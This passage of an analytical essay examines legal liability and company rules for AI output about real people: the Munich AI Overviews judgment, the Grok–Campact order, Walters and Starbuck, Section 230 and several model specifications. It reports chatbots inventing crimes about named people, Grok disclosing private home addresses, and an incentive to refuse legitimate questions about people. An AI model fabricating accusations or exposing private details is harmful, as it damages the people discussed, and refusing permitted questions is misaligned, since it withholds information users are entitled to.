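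Google argued that it was merely a search engine showing other people's information, and that it had to act only after someone pointed out an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted that rule for ordinary search results in 2018, because a search engine can't check the whole web and people can't use the web without one. The Munich court declined to extend the rule because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also compare the text with those pages without contacting their authors, and people could manage without AI Overviews.

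The court added that Google's position would leave the publishers without adequate protection. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made these accusations, and Google would not have had to act on a false claim unless it was obviously unlawful. This is the most convincing part of the judgment, and it applies even more strongly to a chatbot that answers without searching the web, because there would be no other publisher to sue. However, the company would also have no source pages to check the answer against.

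Under German law, a court can order someone to stop violating another's rights without finding fault, so it did not matter whether anyone at Google had been careless. Damages normally require fault, however, and the publishers asked only for a temporary injunction, so the judgment does not show that Google would have to pay for a first mistake it could not have prevented.

Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. Many people read only the headline, so a publisher answers for one that makes a complete statement, even if the article corrects it. The overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable, and the court added that the function would be much less useful if everybody had to check every link. The court did not rule on whether a prominent warning beside the answer would have changed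 the outcome, but under its reasoning a warning would probably not be enough to avoid liability.

The court did not decide whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained twice. Once Google received a complaint, it had to examine the text even if the violation was not obvious.

Some of the sentences were opinions, including the one about dubious practices. The court accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but gave this little weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody had expressed a conviction. It regarded the overview mainly as a commercial service. The opinion also rested on false facts, so the case does not settle how much protection a harsh machine-written opinion would have if its facts were right. The court did not separately weigh the interest of Google's users in receiving the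 answer, which is central to Volokh, Lemley and Henderson's argument. A court ruling on a chatbot's satirical poem could hardly avoid weighing that interest.

Google had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and anonymous customer reviews were not enough. The court did not ban the claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection business, because it did not consider that claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers had not shown that it was false.

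Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. The change in the overview did not protect Google from the order, because the company had made no binding promise backed by a penalty and its algorithms might produce the old claims again. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), so a higher court could rule differently.

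The GDPR did not apply, because it protects only human beings and the plaintiffs were companies. The court applied a corporate version of the personality right, which does not rest on human dignity. Hood or Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murdering his sons, could rely on the full personality right and also bring a claim under data protection law. A person with the same evidence should therefore have at least as good a case as the publishers.

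### Grok and a German campaign group

A German court had made a similar decision before the one in Munich. On September 23, 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued an order against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok (LG Hamburg, 2025). heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that the plaintiff was Campact, an association that runs political campaigns. Grok has its own account on the social network X, where it answers users in public. In August 2025 it posted a list of German organizations, including Campact, that supposedly depended heavily on state money, and cited a television news program and parliamentary reports as sources.

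Campact denied receiving any public money. The court considered the claim that it had damaging in its context, so xAI had to prove the claim was true. xAI submitted nothing to support it. The court held that AI authorship made no difference. Grok's posts described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight. By presenting the posts on its account, xAI had at least adopted them as its own.

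The court made the order without a hearing and gave only a few paragraphs of reasoning, so the order carries less weight than the Munich judgment. Grok's post was also public, and a court could find it harder to say that a company has adopted a sentence that only one user sees. But the Munich court's main reasons, that the company built the system and the words were its own, do not depend on the size of the audience. Neither case concerned an individual, and both courts acted at a preliminary stage on limited evidence.

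### ChatGPT and a radio host

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, lost his case against OpenAI on May 19, 2025, although ChatGPT had invented the accusation against him. In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that the suit accused Walters, who had no part in it, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money.

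Riehl had good reasons to doubt the answer. He sat on the foundation's board, he had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and OpenAI had warned him that it could be wrong. According to AEI, ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he supplied and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025).

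According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, at first refused, without explanation, to dismiss *Walters v OpenAI*. After both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, stresses that Cason had three reasons, each sufficient on its own to defeat the claim.

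Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as a statement of actual facts, given the warnings and what he knew. Walters had argued that a speaker should not escape liability through disclaimers, and called OpenAI "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). His comparison is fair where the only warning is a general line under every answer. Goldman observes that this kind of lawsuit would be pointless if such a line were enough. But Riehl had received much more specific warnings.

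Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would invent things. Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He also had to prove actual malice because he was a public figure, whose program drew 1.2 million listeners for each 15-minute segment. OpenAI's expert testified that its efforts to reduce such errors were "industry-leading", and Walters called no one to contradict this.

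A better-prepared claimant could use the same rule to prove negligence, for example by showing that competitors checked criminal accusations against sources and OpenAI did not. But Goldman points out that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry standard a court would judge it by, which may disadvantage smaller companies.

Finally, Walters could show no damages. He conceded that the answer had not harmed him and that he sought no compensation for actual losses. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law rules out punitive damages unless the claimant has first asked for a correction or retraction, which Walters had not done. To recover presumed damages, which don't require proof of harm, he would have had to prove actual malice, because the false claim concerned a public matter.

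The facts were so favorable to OpenAI that the ruling offers little guidance on the case of a private person whose prospective employer asks ChatGPT about them, believes the answer and withdraws a job offer. That person would not have to prove actual malice in most states, and could show a loss.

### Twenty-two accusations against Robby Starbuck

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, complained to Google long before he sued. In December 2023 he wrote on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee corresponded with him, then told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. He sent written notices to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025.

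Starbuck's complaint in Delaware lists 22 statements dated August 14 to October 17, 2025. According to the complaint, Google's AI tools wrote that women had accused him of rape and that he had stalked a former wife, who does not exist, taken part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol, and shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says the tools also made up sources. In its motion, Google did not argue that the statements were true.

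Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on July 24, 2026 (Adams, 2026). The judge did not rule on truth or liability. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks whether the plaintiff could possibly win, even if that is unlikely. Delaware courts call this standard "minimal", and it is easier to meet than the federal one. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that a model's output can be defamatory, and Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable.

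Google said Starbuck had not shown who received the statements. He had mentioned two people who approached him about such claims, and output from Google's AI stating that 2,843,917 users had received false information about him. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust the output of a system he accused of constantly producing falsehoods. Adams still let the figure stand because it might be true.

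She reasoned the same way about another of the AI's statements, that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. If that were accurate, she argued, Google would have acted deliberately, although she acknowledged that the theory was sensational. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this as a case of a chatbot allegedly incriminating its maker. The chatbot's statement is poor evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to the company's usage records or its executives' motives, and it can make up a precise number or a confession just as it can make up a former wife.

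The notices to Google's legal department are a much stronger basis for the claim. If they identified the false statements, and the people responsible for the output knew about them and did nothing, a jury could infer actual malice. Starbuck will have to prove that particular people at Google had this knowledge, because actual malice depends on the state of mind of the people responsible, not of the company as a whole. Neither side gave the notices to the court, so nobody outside the case knows exactly what they contained. Google also complained that Starbuck had not explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams did not require that explanation yet, but whether Google had a reliable remedy other than blocking Starbuck's name could matter a great deal at trial.

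Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams replied that the Georgia court had examined evidence about the warnings and Riehl's situation, while she had no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. She also noted that Delaware law does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires him to claim real harm, but Adams held that the distress he described, including his fear of attack, was enough for now.

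James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, is also suing Google over AI Overviews, the product in the Munich judgment. He alleges that it described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited a Wikipedia article that did not mention a life sentence. Keene went into a prison to obtain a confession from a suspected serial killer, so Google's model may have confused the two men. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that the false statements had continued until at least late September. The Munich publishers got their order about four months after the first overview, while Keene was still arguing about his complaint more than a year after his case reached federal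 court.

The table sets the Munich judgment beside the two American rulings whose reasoning is known in detail.

| | Munich judgment | *Walters* | *Starbuck* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Google, because the overview is its own content | The judge applied the standard for a publisher to OpenAI | Left open; Google assumed that output can be defamatory |
| Fault required | None for an injunction | At least negligence, and actual malice for a public figure | Actual malice, because both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure |
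| Effect of disclaimers | Source links and general awareness of AI errors were no excuse | They helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault | Undecided, because the court had no evidence of them |
| Effect of notice | Google had to check the text, even for violations that were not obvious | Walters had asked for no correction, so he could not get punitive damages | Ignoring it may help to prove actual malice |
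| Remedy | An order to stop, with fines for each breach | None | None so far; the case may proceed to discovery |

### Why Section 230 may not protect generated text

Section 230, enacted in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The statute defines such a provider as anyone wholly or partly responsible for creating or developing the information. A reader who posts a libel in a newspaper's online comments fits that definition, but when ChatGPT writes that Walters embezzled money, no other person appears to have supplied the claim.

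AI companies can argue that Section 230 protects them because models learn from text that other people wrote. They can also cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which a federal appeals court applied Section 230 to a Google search preview. The preview showed Colin O'Kroley's name directly after words about indecency with a child, which came from an unrelated case listed next to his. Google's software had shortened the text automatically, and the court held that this did not make Google the author.

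But both pieces of text in O'Kroley's preview came from somebody else's page. A model that composes a new accusation does much more than shorten a text. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that when AI generates poetry or polemics, it creates content that Section 230 would not protect. The Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said that they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

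A company's legal position is stronger the more closely its model follows its source. If a model quotes a newspaper's false accusation word for word, the newspaper supplied the information, and Section 230 could well apply. An accurate paraphrase is harder to classify. If the model adds a crime that the source does not mention, as Keene alleges happened, the company is at least partly responsible for creating the statement. The Munich court relied on a similar distinction when it denied Google the protection that EU law gives services that host other people's content.

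Section 230 protects a website even after someone has told it that a post is false. If it also covered generated text, the notices Starbuck sent would not matter, and American law would be much further from German law than these cases suggest. Neither ruling settled whether it does, because Cason decided *Walters* on other grounds and Google did not raise Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's suit.

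### What the two laws encourage companies to do

Under both German and American law, a knowingly false accusation deserves no protection. A company that receives good evidence that its model has falsely accused someone of a crime, and lets the model repeat the accusation, risks losing in court in both countries. The two legal systems differ on the model's first false answer. A German court can order the company to stop straight away, and expects the company to prove a damaging claim. An American claimant has to show fault and usually falsity, which is very difficult for a public figure unless the company has ignored a warning.

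Both laws therefore give companies a reason to correct errors after a complaint, although the reason under German law is more immediate. But a fraudster can send the same letter as an innocent publisher, and a company that receives thousands of complaints may find it cheaper to delete everything people object to than to investigate. American courts limit this danger in defamation cases by not treating a mere denial as proof that the speaker knew a statement was false. In the European cases about search results, the person complaining has to supply reasonable evidence of the error, and an AI company could sensibly ask for the same.

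The American rulings also give companies a reason to hedge. A general warning is easy to add, and in *Walters* it helped the company win, but readers can't tell from it which answer is wrong. In Munich, the overview used the word "alleged" in its list of the scam's features, but the court still banned the claims beneath it. A warning about the particular answer would be more useful, for example that the model found no source for a conviction. Leaving out an unsourced accusation would be better still.

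Neither law gives a company much reason to let its model answer questions about a person, since neither Hood nor a voter could easily sue if ChatGPT refused to discuss him. The German order may even encourage refusal, because Google could not escape it by showing that the text had changed. To avoid the order, Google would have had to make a binding promise about the output of a system that writes a somewhat different answer each time. German courts can fine a company only for a culpable breach, so serious precautions give it a defense, but a block on the name is easier to explain to a judge. In the United States, political pressure can have the same effect without a judgment. In November 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from a website for developers after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented a rape allegation about her.

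## What AI companies have written into their rules

The law gives companies reasons to correct false accusations and to hedge, but it rarely specifies how a model should answer an ordinary question about a person. Companies decide that in their model specifications and in usage policies, which set out what customers may do with a model. A user could break a usage policy by publishing an insult that the model was right to write as a private joke. OpenAI's Model Spec covers people in the most detail, and its October 27, 2025, version explains the rules with examples.

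### Who can override a rule

In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one:

- Root rules come only from the Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies. Nobody can switch them off in a conversation, and OpenAI's own system messages can't either.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by type of user.
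- Developer instructions come from the companies that build applications on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are the weakest defaults, and context alone can displace them. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly accepted swearing.

Some of OpenAI's rules have user-level authority, meaning they apply by default unless a user or developer explicitly asks for something else. Web pages and uploaded files normally have no authority, so if someone writes on their website that AI models must not discuss them, the model should treat this as information rather than an order.

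The person being discussed therefore does not give instructions at any level. A root rule can still protect them from everyone in the conversation, but the user can waive a user-level rule, even one that protects someone else.

### Private details

OpenAI places its privacy rule at the root level, which means developers and users cannot override it. When a user asks for someone's private or sensitive details, the model must refuse, "even if the information is available somewhere online". For public figures, the model should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

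OpenAI illustrates the rule with a user in Toronto who wants the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details for the mayor's office, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a mistake. If the user asks for the mayor's personal cell number, the model should decline and offer the office's details again. In another example, the model should list real estate agents in Plano, Texas, with their contact information, because they advertise their services.

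Another user wants to propose a business partnership and asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details of every employee of a company called Acme. OpenAI wants the model to suggest a better way to approach the company rather than flatly refuse. It also rejects an answer in which the model collects names from LinkedIn, guesses email addresses by seeing which messages bounce, and looks up homes in Chicago's property records. Those records are public, and American law would usually let a person search them.

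The result changes when the user supplies the data. If a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should produce it. OpenAI reasons that reformatting material the user already has adds little risk. The model must not add or infer missing details, or fetch restricted material from a link.

This exception leaves a gap in the protection against compiled profiles. The privacy rule applies if a user asks the model to search for everything about a neighbor, but the exception probably allows the model to summarize a dozen pages about the neighbor that the user pastes in. OpenAI's reasoning works well for translation or spelling, but in a profile, combining the information causes much of the harm, as the US Supreme Court recognized when it let the FBI withhold compiled criminal records.

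### When context matters

OpenAI writes that whether information is private or sensitive depends partly on context. But it also classes sensitive personal data as restricted content, and the only contextual exception it allows is for work on the user's own material, not for informational or historical purposes.

These statements are compatible if context decides only whether a fact is private. The mayor's cell phone number is private, unlike the office number, so even a journalist with an excellent reason to call can't have it.

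Illness is harder to fit into this scheme. President Mitterrand's cancer is a medical fact about a named man, but the main reason to discuss it freely today is historical. A model that considers the history first will conclude that the fact is no longer private. A model that first labels all health information sensitive would have to refuse to discuss it, even though the European Court of Human Rights held that France could not permanently ban the sale of a book about it.

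The harm test is also hard to apply to a politician in office. An accurate report of a serious illness may end a politician's career, but voters want to know about it because it is serious. OpenAI does not distinguish harm to a politician's career from harm to their safety, so a model that applies the rule cautiously could withhold information that voters need.

OpenAI's rule is unclear on old convictions. A question about who somebody is isn't obviously a request for private information. The wider ban on producing sensitive data would apply if a twenty-year-old conviction counts as sensitive, but OpenAI does not say whether it does.

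### False accusations

OpenAI treats invented accusations mainly as mistakes. Its examples of errors a model might make while trying to do its job include wrong medication dosages and damaging falsehoods about a person that social media may amplify. The remedies are general, such as avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's privacy rule adds that a model should cite sources for personal data when possible.

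A stricter rule would forbid a model from attributing a crime to a named person without a source. A model that followed it would not have produced the stories about Brian Hood and Arve Hjalmar Holmen. The rule might not have protected the Munich publishers, because Google's overview listed sources that did not support the claims. A useful rule would have to require that the source contain the accusation.

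### Insults

By contrast, OpenAI placed its rule against abuse at the user level. Under it, a model should not engage in gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity toward individuals unless someone explicitly instructs it to and the instruction does not conflict with other rules.

In one example, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the model should sympathize without mocking the coworker. In another, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and it should. OpenAI gives no example there of a user who wants the model to humiliate somebody else, although the wording of the rule allows it.

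Other rules limit some content even when the user asks for it. A root rule forbids hateful content about groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. When a user wants help taunting a boy at school for being gay, the model should refuse and offer jokes that put nobody down. A system-level rule restricts explicit sexual material, except in artistic and some other contexts.

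A model following OpenAI's rules should write a crude poem about a politician's record and vanity if a user asks for one. It should leave out lines that demean the politician's ethnic group or religion, and it would probably be cautious about explicit sexual humiliation. The result might resemble what remained of Jan Böhmermann's poem after the Hamburg court banned most of it, though the reasons behind OpenAI's rules differ from the court's.

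### Changes since October 2025

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for teenage users. The August 2026 revision covered teenagers again and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could help when a user asks why a named person went to prison when that person never did. Neither note mentions the rules on privacy or abuse.

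OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, reorganized the document around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. The people affected can include the person being discussed. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI dropped a section telling models to love humanity, a change OpenAI described as retiring guidance on style.

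Privacy very likely remains fixed, because the new version lists the exposure of private information as a reason for having root rules. The treatment of insults is less settled, since OpenAI also adjusted some of its defaults.

### European on privacy, American on ridicule?

On one interpretation, the Model Spec combines the two legal traditions. Its treatment of personal details resembles European data protection law, because neither a detail's truth nor its availability online justifies disclosing it. On ridicule, it is closer to American law, because a user can have the model mock a politician without showing that the mockery contributes to public debate. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gives this reading some support. The company committed to intellectual freedom, meaning that people should be able to explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions, but treated violations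 of personal privacy as a limit.

The resemblance to European law is limited. OpenAI's examples mostly concern contact details, identity numbers and bank cards, which Americans also protect from thieves and stalkers, whereas the GDPR covers even hobbies. The Model Spec also gives the person discussed no procedure for demanding a correction. In Europe, the alumni directory would be personal data no matter who uploaded it. OpenAI's written rules are stricter than European courts in one respect. Those courts give great weight to history and public debate, but OpenAI doesn't accept either as a reason to disclose restricted information.

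OpenAI's rules don't closely match American law either. The First Amendment protects most hateful speech, but OpenAI bans it in a root-level rule, which developers and users cannot override. American law also doesn't presume that speech should be polite, whereas OpenAI's models are supposed to be civil until a user asks otherwise.

Practical concerns about risk and customer choice explain the text better, and a company could have arrived at these rules from them without consulting either legal tradition. OpenAI says it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the weakest level and to fix rules only where it considers this necessary. Nobody can take back a home address once a stalker has it. Tastes in humor vary, and a rude poem that only one user reads usually does little damage.

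### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution contains seven absolute prohibitions, including ones on weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children. None concerns privacy, insult or defamation, and the constitution has no counterpart to OpenAI's privacy rule.

Anthropic instead lists privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among many values that Claude should weigh, along with access to information and creative expression. Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how severe and reversible a harm would be, and whether the people who bear the risk consented to it. Considering consent favors the person discussed, who has not agreed to the risk.

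When a request's purpose is unclear, Anthropic recommends that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask whether a named electrician holds a license. Nearly all want to hire an electrician, and the answer can hardly hurt anyone. If a thousand people ask where and when a named woman goes running, most may be harmless, but a single stalker could seriously harm her. This method allows distinctions that OpenAI's categories miss, but it is less predictable because two careful people could imagine different senders.

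The constitution's honesty requirements apply to false accusations. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and express no more confidence than the evidence supports. The second requirement matters more here, because a model that invents a crime has usually made an error rather than told a lie. Anthropic applies both requirements to sincere claims, not to fiction or role-play that a user requests, so neither rules out a satirical poem.

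Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives users some protections that businesses deploying Claude cannot remove. For instance, Claude should refuse to demean users in ways they would not want, or to help collect their data illegally. The constitution has no similar list for people who are only the subject of a conversation.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 adds stricter rules for customers. They may not use Claude to gather or misuse non-public contact details or health data without permission, or to shame, humiliate or harass people.

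Anthropic also publishes the system instructions for its own website and apps, in documents such as *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). In May 2025, it instructed its Claude 4 models to avoid creative writing about real, named public figures. Read literally, this rule was stricter than German criminal law, since it would have ruled out even a mild poem calling Chancellor Merz "Pinocchio". It did not apply to developers using the models through Anthropic's API. Anthropic rewrites these instructions for new models, so a rule like this can appear or disappear while the constitution stays the same.

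### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Google's prohibited use policy for generative AI, revised in December 2024, forbids users to generate content that facilitates harassment, bullying or "the insulting of others". Those words alone would cover most political satire, but Google may make exceptions for artistic or educational purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. The policy also prohibits tracking people without their agreement and using personal data without legally required consent.

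Separate guidelines for Google's Gemini app address false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, but do not list reputation. Robby Starbuck's complaint that Google's AI tools called him a rapist is mainly about reputation, although such a claim can also cause a person to lose work or put them in danger.

Meta is one of the few developers to mention defamation. Its April 2025 policy for Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download, forbids creating defamatory statements and disclosing or inferring sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. Yet in its suggested system instructions for the same models, Meta told them they need not be respectful when a user wants something rude. The two documents are consistent if the rudeness doesn't include harassment or false claims, but a model will have trouble identifying that boundary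 from a single request.

xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy prohibits violating a person's privacy or right of publicity, an American legal protection against commercial use of someone's name or image. It also prohibits pornographic depictions of people. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. That condition would have excluded the unsupported claim about Campact's funding that Grok posted the following month.

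Written rules do little if staff can quietly change a model's instructions. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions led to frequent antisemitic comments in July 2025. The risk framework xAI issued that August described no measures to prevent another such change.

Mistral is based in France, but its rules only partly follow the dignity-based tradition. The moderation tool it released in November 2024 flags requests for personal details, including full names. It has no category for defamation, or for insults unrelated to a protected characteristic or a threat. Developers may choose whether to use the tool, and many of Mistral's downloadable models come with the Apache 2.0 license, which doesn't restrict what people write with them.

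Chinese law gives developers less room to choose. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 require providers and users to respect other people's image, reputation, honor, privacy and personal information. That list resembles the German personality right, but the same rules also protect state power and "core socialist values", so a Chinese model may refuse to mock an official for reasons unrelated to the official's dignity. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, forbids defamatory, offensive and abusive content in its terms. But it has released some of its best-known models, including R1, under the MIT license, which has no such conditions, so someone who runs R1 on their own computer may not have accepted those terms.

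The table compares these texts. OpenAI's entries and most of Anthropic's describe how the model should behave. The other entries mainly restrict customers or describe a tool for developers.

| Company | Private details | Public figures | Insult or satire | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fixed ban, even if the details are online; the user's own material is an exception | May share what is generally public and unlikely to cause harm | No gratuitous abuse by default; a user can ask for it, within limits | Treated as errors to reduce; citations for personal data when possible |
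| Anthropic | A value to weigh; customers may not gather non-public details without permission | No definition; app instructions in 2025 avoided creative writing about them | No fixed rule for Claude; customers may not humiliate people | Claude should be truthful and no more confident than the evidence allows |
| Google | No use of personal data without legally required consent | No separate rule | Insults prohibited, with possible artistic exceptions | Gemini guidelines cover harm to health, safety or finances, not reputation |
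| Meta (Llama 4) | No disclosure or inference of sensitive details without a legal right | No separate rule | Harassment prohibited; suggested instructions allowed rudeness | Defamation prohibited |
| xAI | No violation of privacy | No separate rule | Grok could be politically incorrect | Politically incorrect claims had to be well substantiated |
| Mistral (moderation tool) | Flags requests for personal details | No separate category | Flags hatred and threats, not insult as such | No category |
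| DeepSeek | Chinese law protects privacy and personal information | No separate rule | Offensive and abusive content prohibited | Defamation prohibited |

None of the seven companies states in these texts that it follows the dignity-based or the speech-protective tradition. Several refer to whatever law applies. Google mentions legally required consent, Anthropic's usage policy mentions applicable privacy laws, and Meta allows the use of sensitive data only where applicable law gives a right to it. OpenAI tells its models to operate within applicable law, including local law.

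Rules that refer to the law don't settle much when countries' laws disagree. For example, a rule that forbids unlawful profiles means different things in the United States and in Europe. DeepSeek's terms choose the law of mainland China, but they govern its contract with the user, which the person being discussed has not signed.

### Who counts as a public figure

Only OpenAI's privacy rule distinguishes public figures from other people, and it does not define a public figure. A model has to classify a person within seconds, often from little more than a name.

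A model can avoid the problem by considering how each piece of information relates to someone's public role, instead of first classifying the whole person. In the Toronto example, the mayor is a public figure, but the office number is public and the personal number is not. The US Supreme Court did something similar in *Gertz* when it treated some people as public only for the controversy they had joined, and European judges consider a report's subject as well as the person's fame.

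Suppose a stranger films a woman shouting at a waiter, and millions watch the video, though she never sought the attention. A model could fairly describe the incident and the reaction to someone who asks about the video. It should not supply her employer or street, because the public argument doesn't depend on them and people angry with her could use them. If someone types in her name three years later, the model has little reason to begin with the video. This follows the approach of the European archive cases.

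A local business owner is an easier case because the Plano example covers most of it. Prices, licenses and published reviews are business matters, unlike the owner's divorce. A piano teacher who works from home is harder. If she advertises her address to attract pupils, a model can give it to someone looking for lessons. It would be inappropriate to give the same address to someone asking where she lives, especially a user who has just described her as a former girlfriend.

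A former official should expect questions about decisions made in office for as long as those decisions matter. An illness that began after retirement is usually private, unless the person is seeking office again. A model with old training data may treat a mayor who left office last year as a serving politician, or a candidate who announced yesterday as a private citizen, so it should check current sources before deciding how much to share.

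When a model is still unsure whether someone is a public figure, the kind of information requested is a better guide than a guess about fame. The model can withhold addresses, daily routines and health details, because disclosure is hard to undo. It can answer questions about conduct in a public role and name its sources, because refusing would leave voters and customers less able to judge that conduct.

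A developer could write this into a specification in a few lines, but examples would probably teach a model more. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 revision have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. A retired councilor's old conviction for drunk driving would be a harder and more useful example than the mayor's personal cell phone number, which is an easy case.

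## What models do when asked about people

OpenAI's rules require its models to refuse requests for a person's private phone number. But the journalist Matt Novak reported in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) that ChatGPT had given out his number, while Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused to. His experience shows that the rule can fail, but to find out how often, researchers have to ask about many people and decide what to count.

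A model asked about Brian Hood could refuse to discuss him, omit the bribery affair, invent a prison term, or judge him, for instance by calling him a troublemaker. A study that counts only refusals misses the other three. Answers may also vary with the user's location, the language of the question and the nationality of the person discussed. These factors often coincide in ordinary use, because people in Berlin mostly ask in German and often about Germans. A study has to change one factor at a time to learn which of them affect the answers.

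### Refusals

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia to "tell me about" 2,371 political figures. They asked in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, and collected 156,486 answers. A separate model compared each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary and marked it as a match, a mismatch or a refusal.

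Only 3.3 percent of the answers were refusals, but the rate varied by model, language and the person's country. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, which doesn't fit the idea that American companies simply export American free speech.

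Some of these refusals were harmless, such as Gemini's reply that there were two prominent men called Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an astronaut. The models are also old, dating from 2024. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) found refusal rates from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 10 percent for Grok 4.3, though for political requests in general.

Companies differed much more over home addresses. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, published in December 2025, Dupré described giving Grok the names of 33 people with no public role, in some cases adding only the word "address". Grok returned a correct current home address for ten of them and an outdated one for seven, and it flatly refused only once. It often added phone numbers and relatives' addresses without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests,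 but Dupré doesn't report how many. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that Grok had no dependable safeguard.

A refusal may also protect people less than it seems to. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked four chatbots for "someone's home address" without naming anyone, and all four refused. When he asked Gemini where else he could look, it named several people-search websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that compiles a profile from little more than a name and an affiliation. Each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3, and over 90 percent of the facts were correct. Because they designed the agent for profiling, it shows what the technology can do, not what a chatbot does by default.

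The closest evidence on the insulting poem concerns jokes about groups. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that models refused more often when an American speaker made fun of Chinese or Yemeni people than when the roles were reversed. A poem about President Erdoğan targets a politician's record as well as a nationality, so models may treat it differently.

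### Omissions

Omissions are harder to measure, because someone has to decide what an answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues used agreement among the models as the standard. If at least 80 percent of the models mentioned that a person had committed, say, a war crime, the researchers recorded an omission for any model that didn't. They applied the same rule to contributions and harms to human rights and to the UN's development goals. In English, GPT-4o left out at least one such crime for 9 percent of the 310 figures in one group of developed countries.

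Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them, so a count of refusals alone would have made it look open. The omission scores may be unreliable, though. Most of the models that set the standard were Western, and they reached a consensus on crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, and Noels and colleagues did not correct for length.

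An omission isn't always a fault, either. European law generally favors leaving a private person's twenty-year-old conviction out of a general answer, but a score of this kind, applied to private people, would penalize a model for omitting it.

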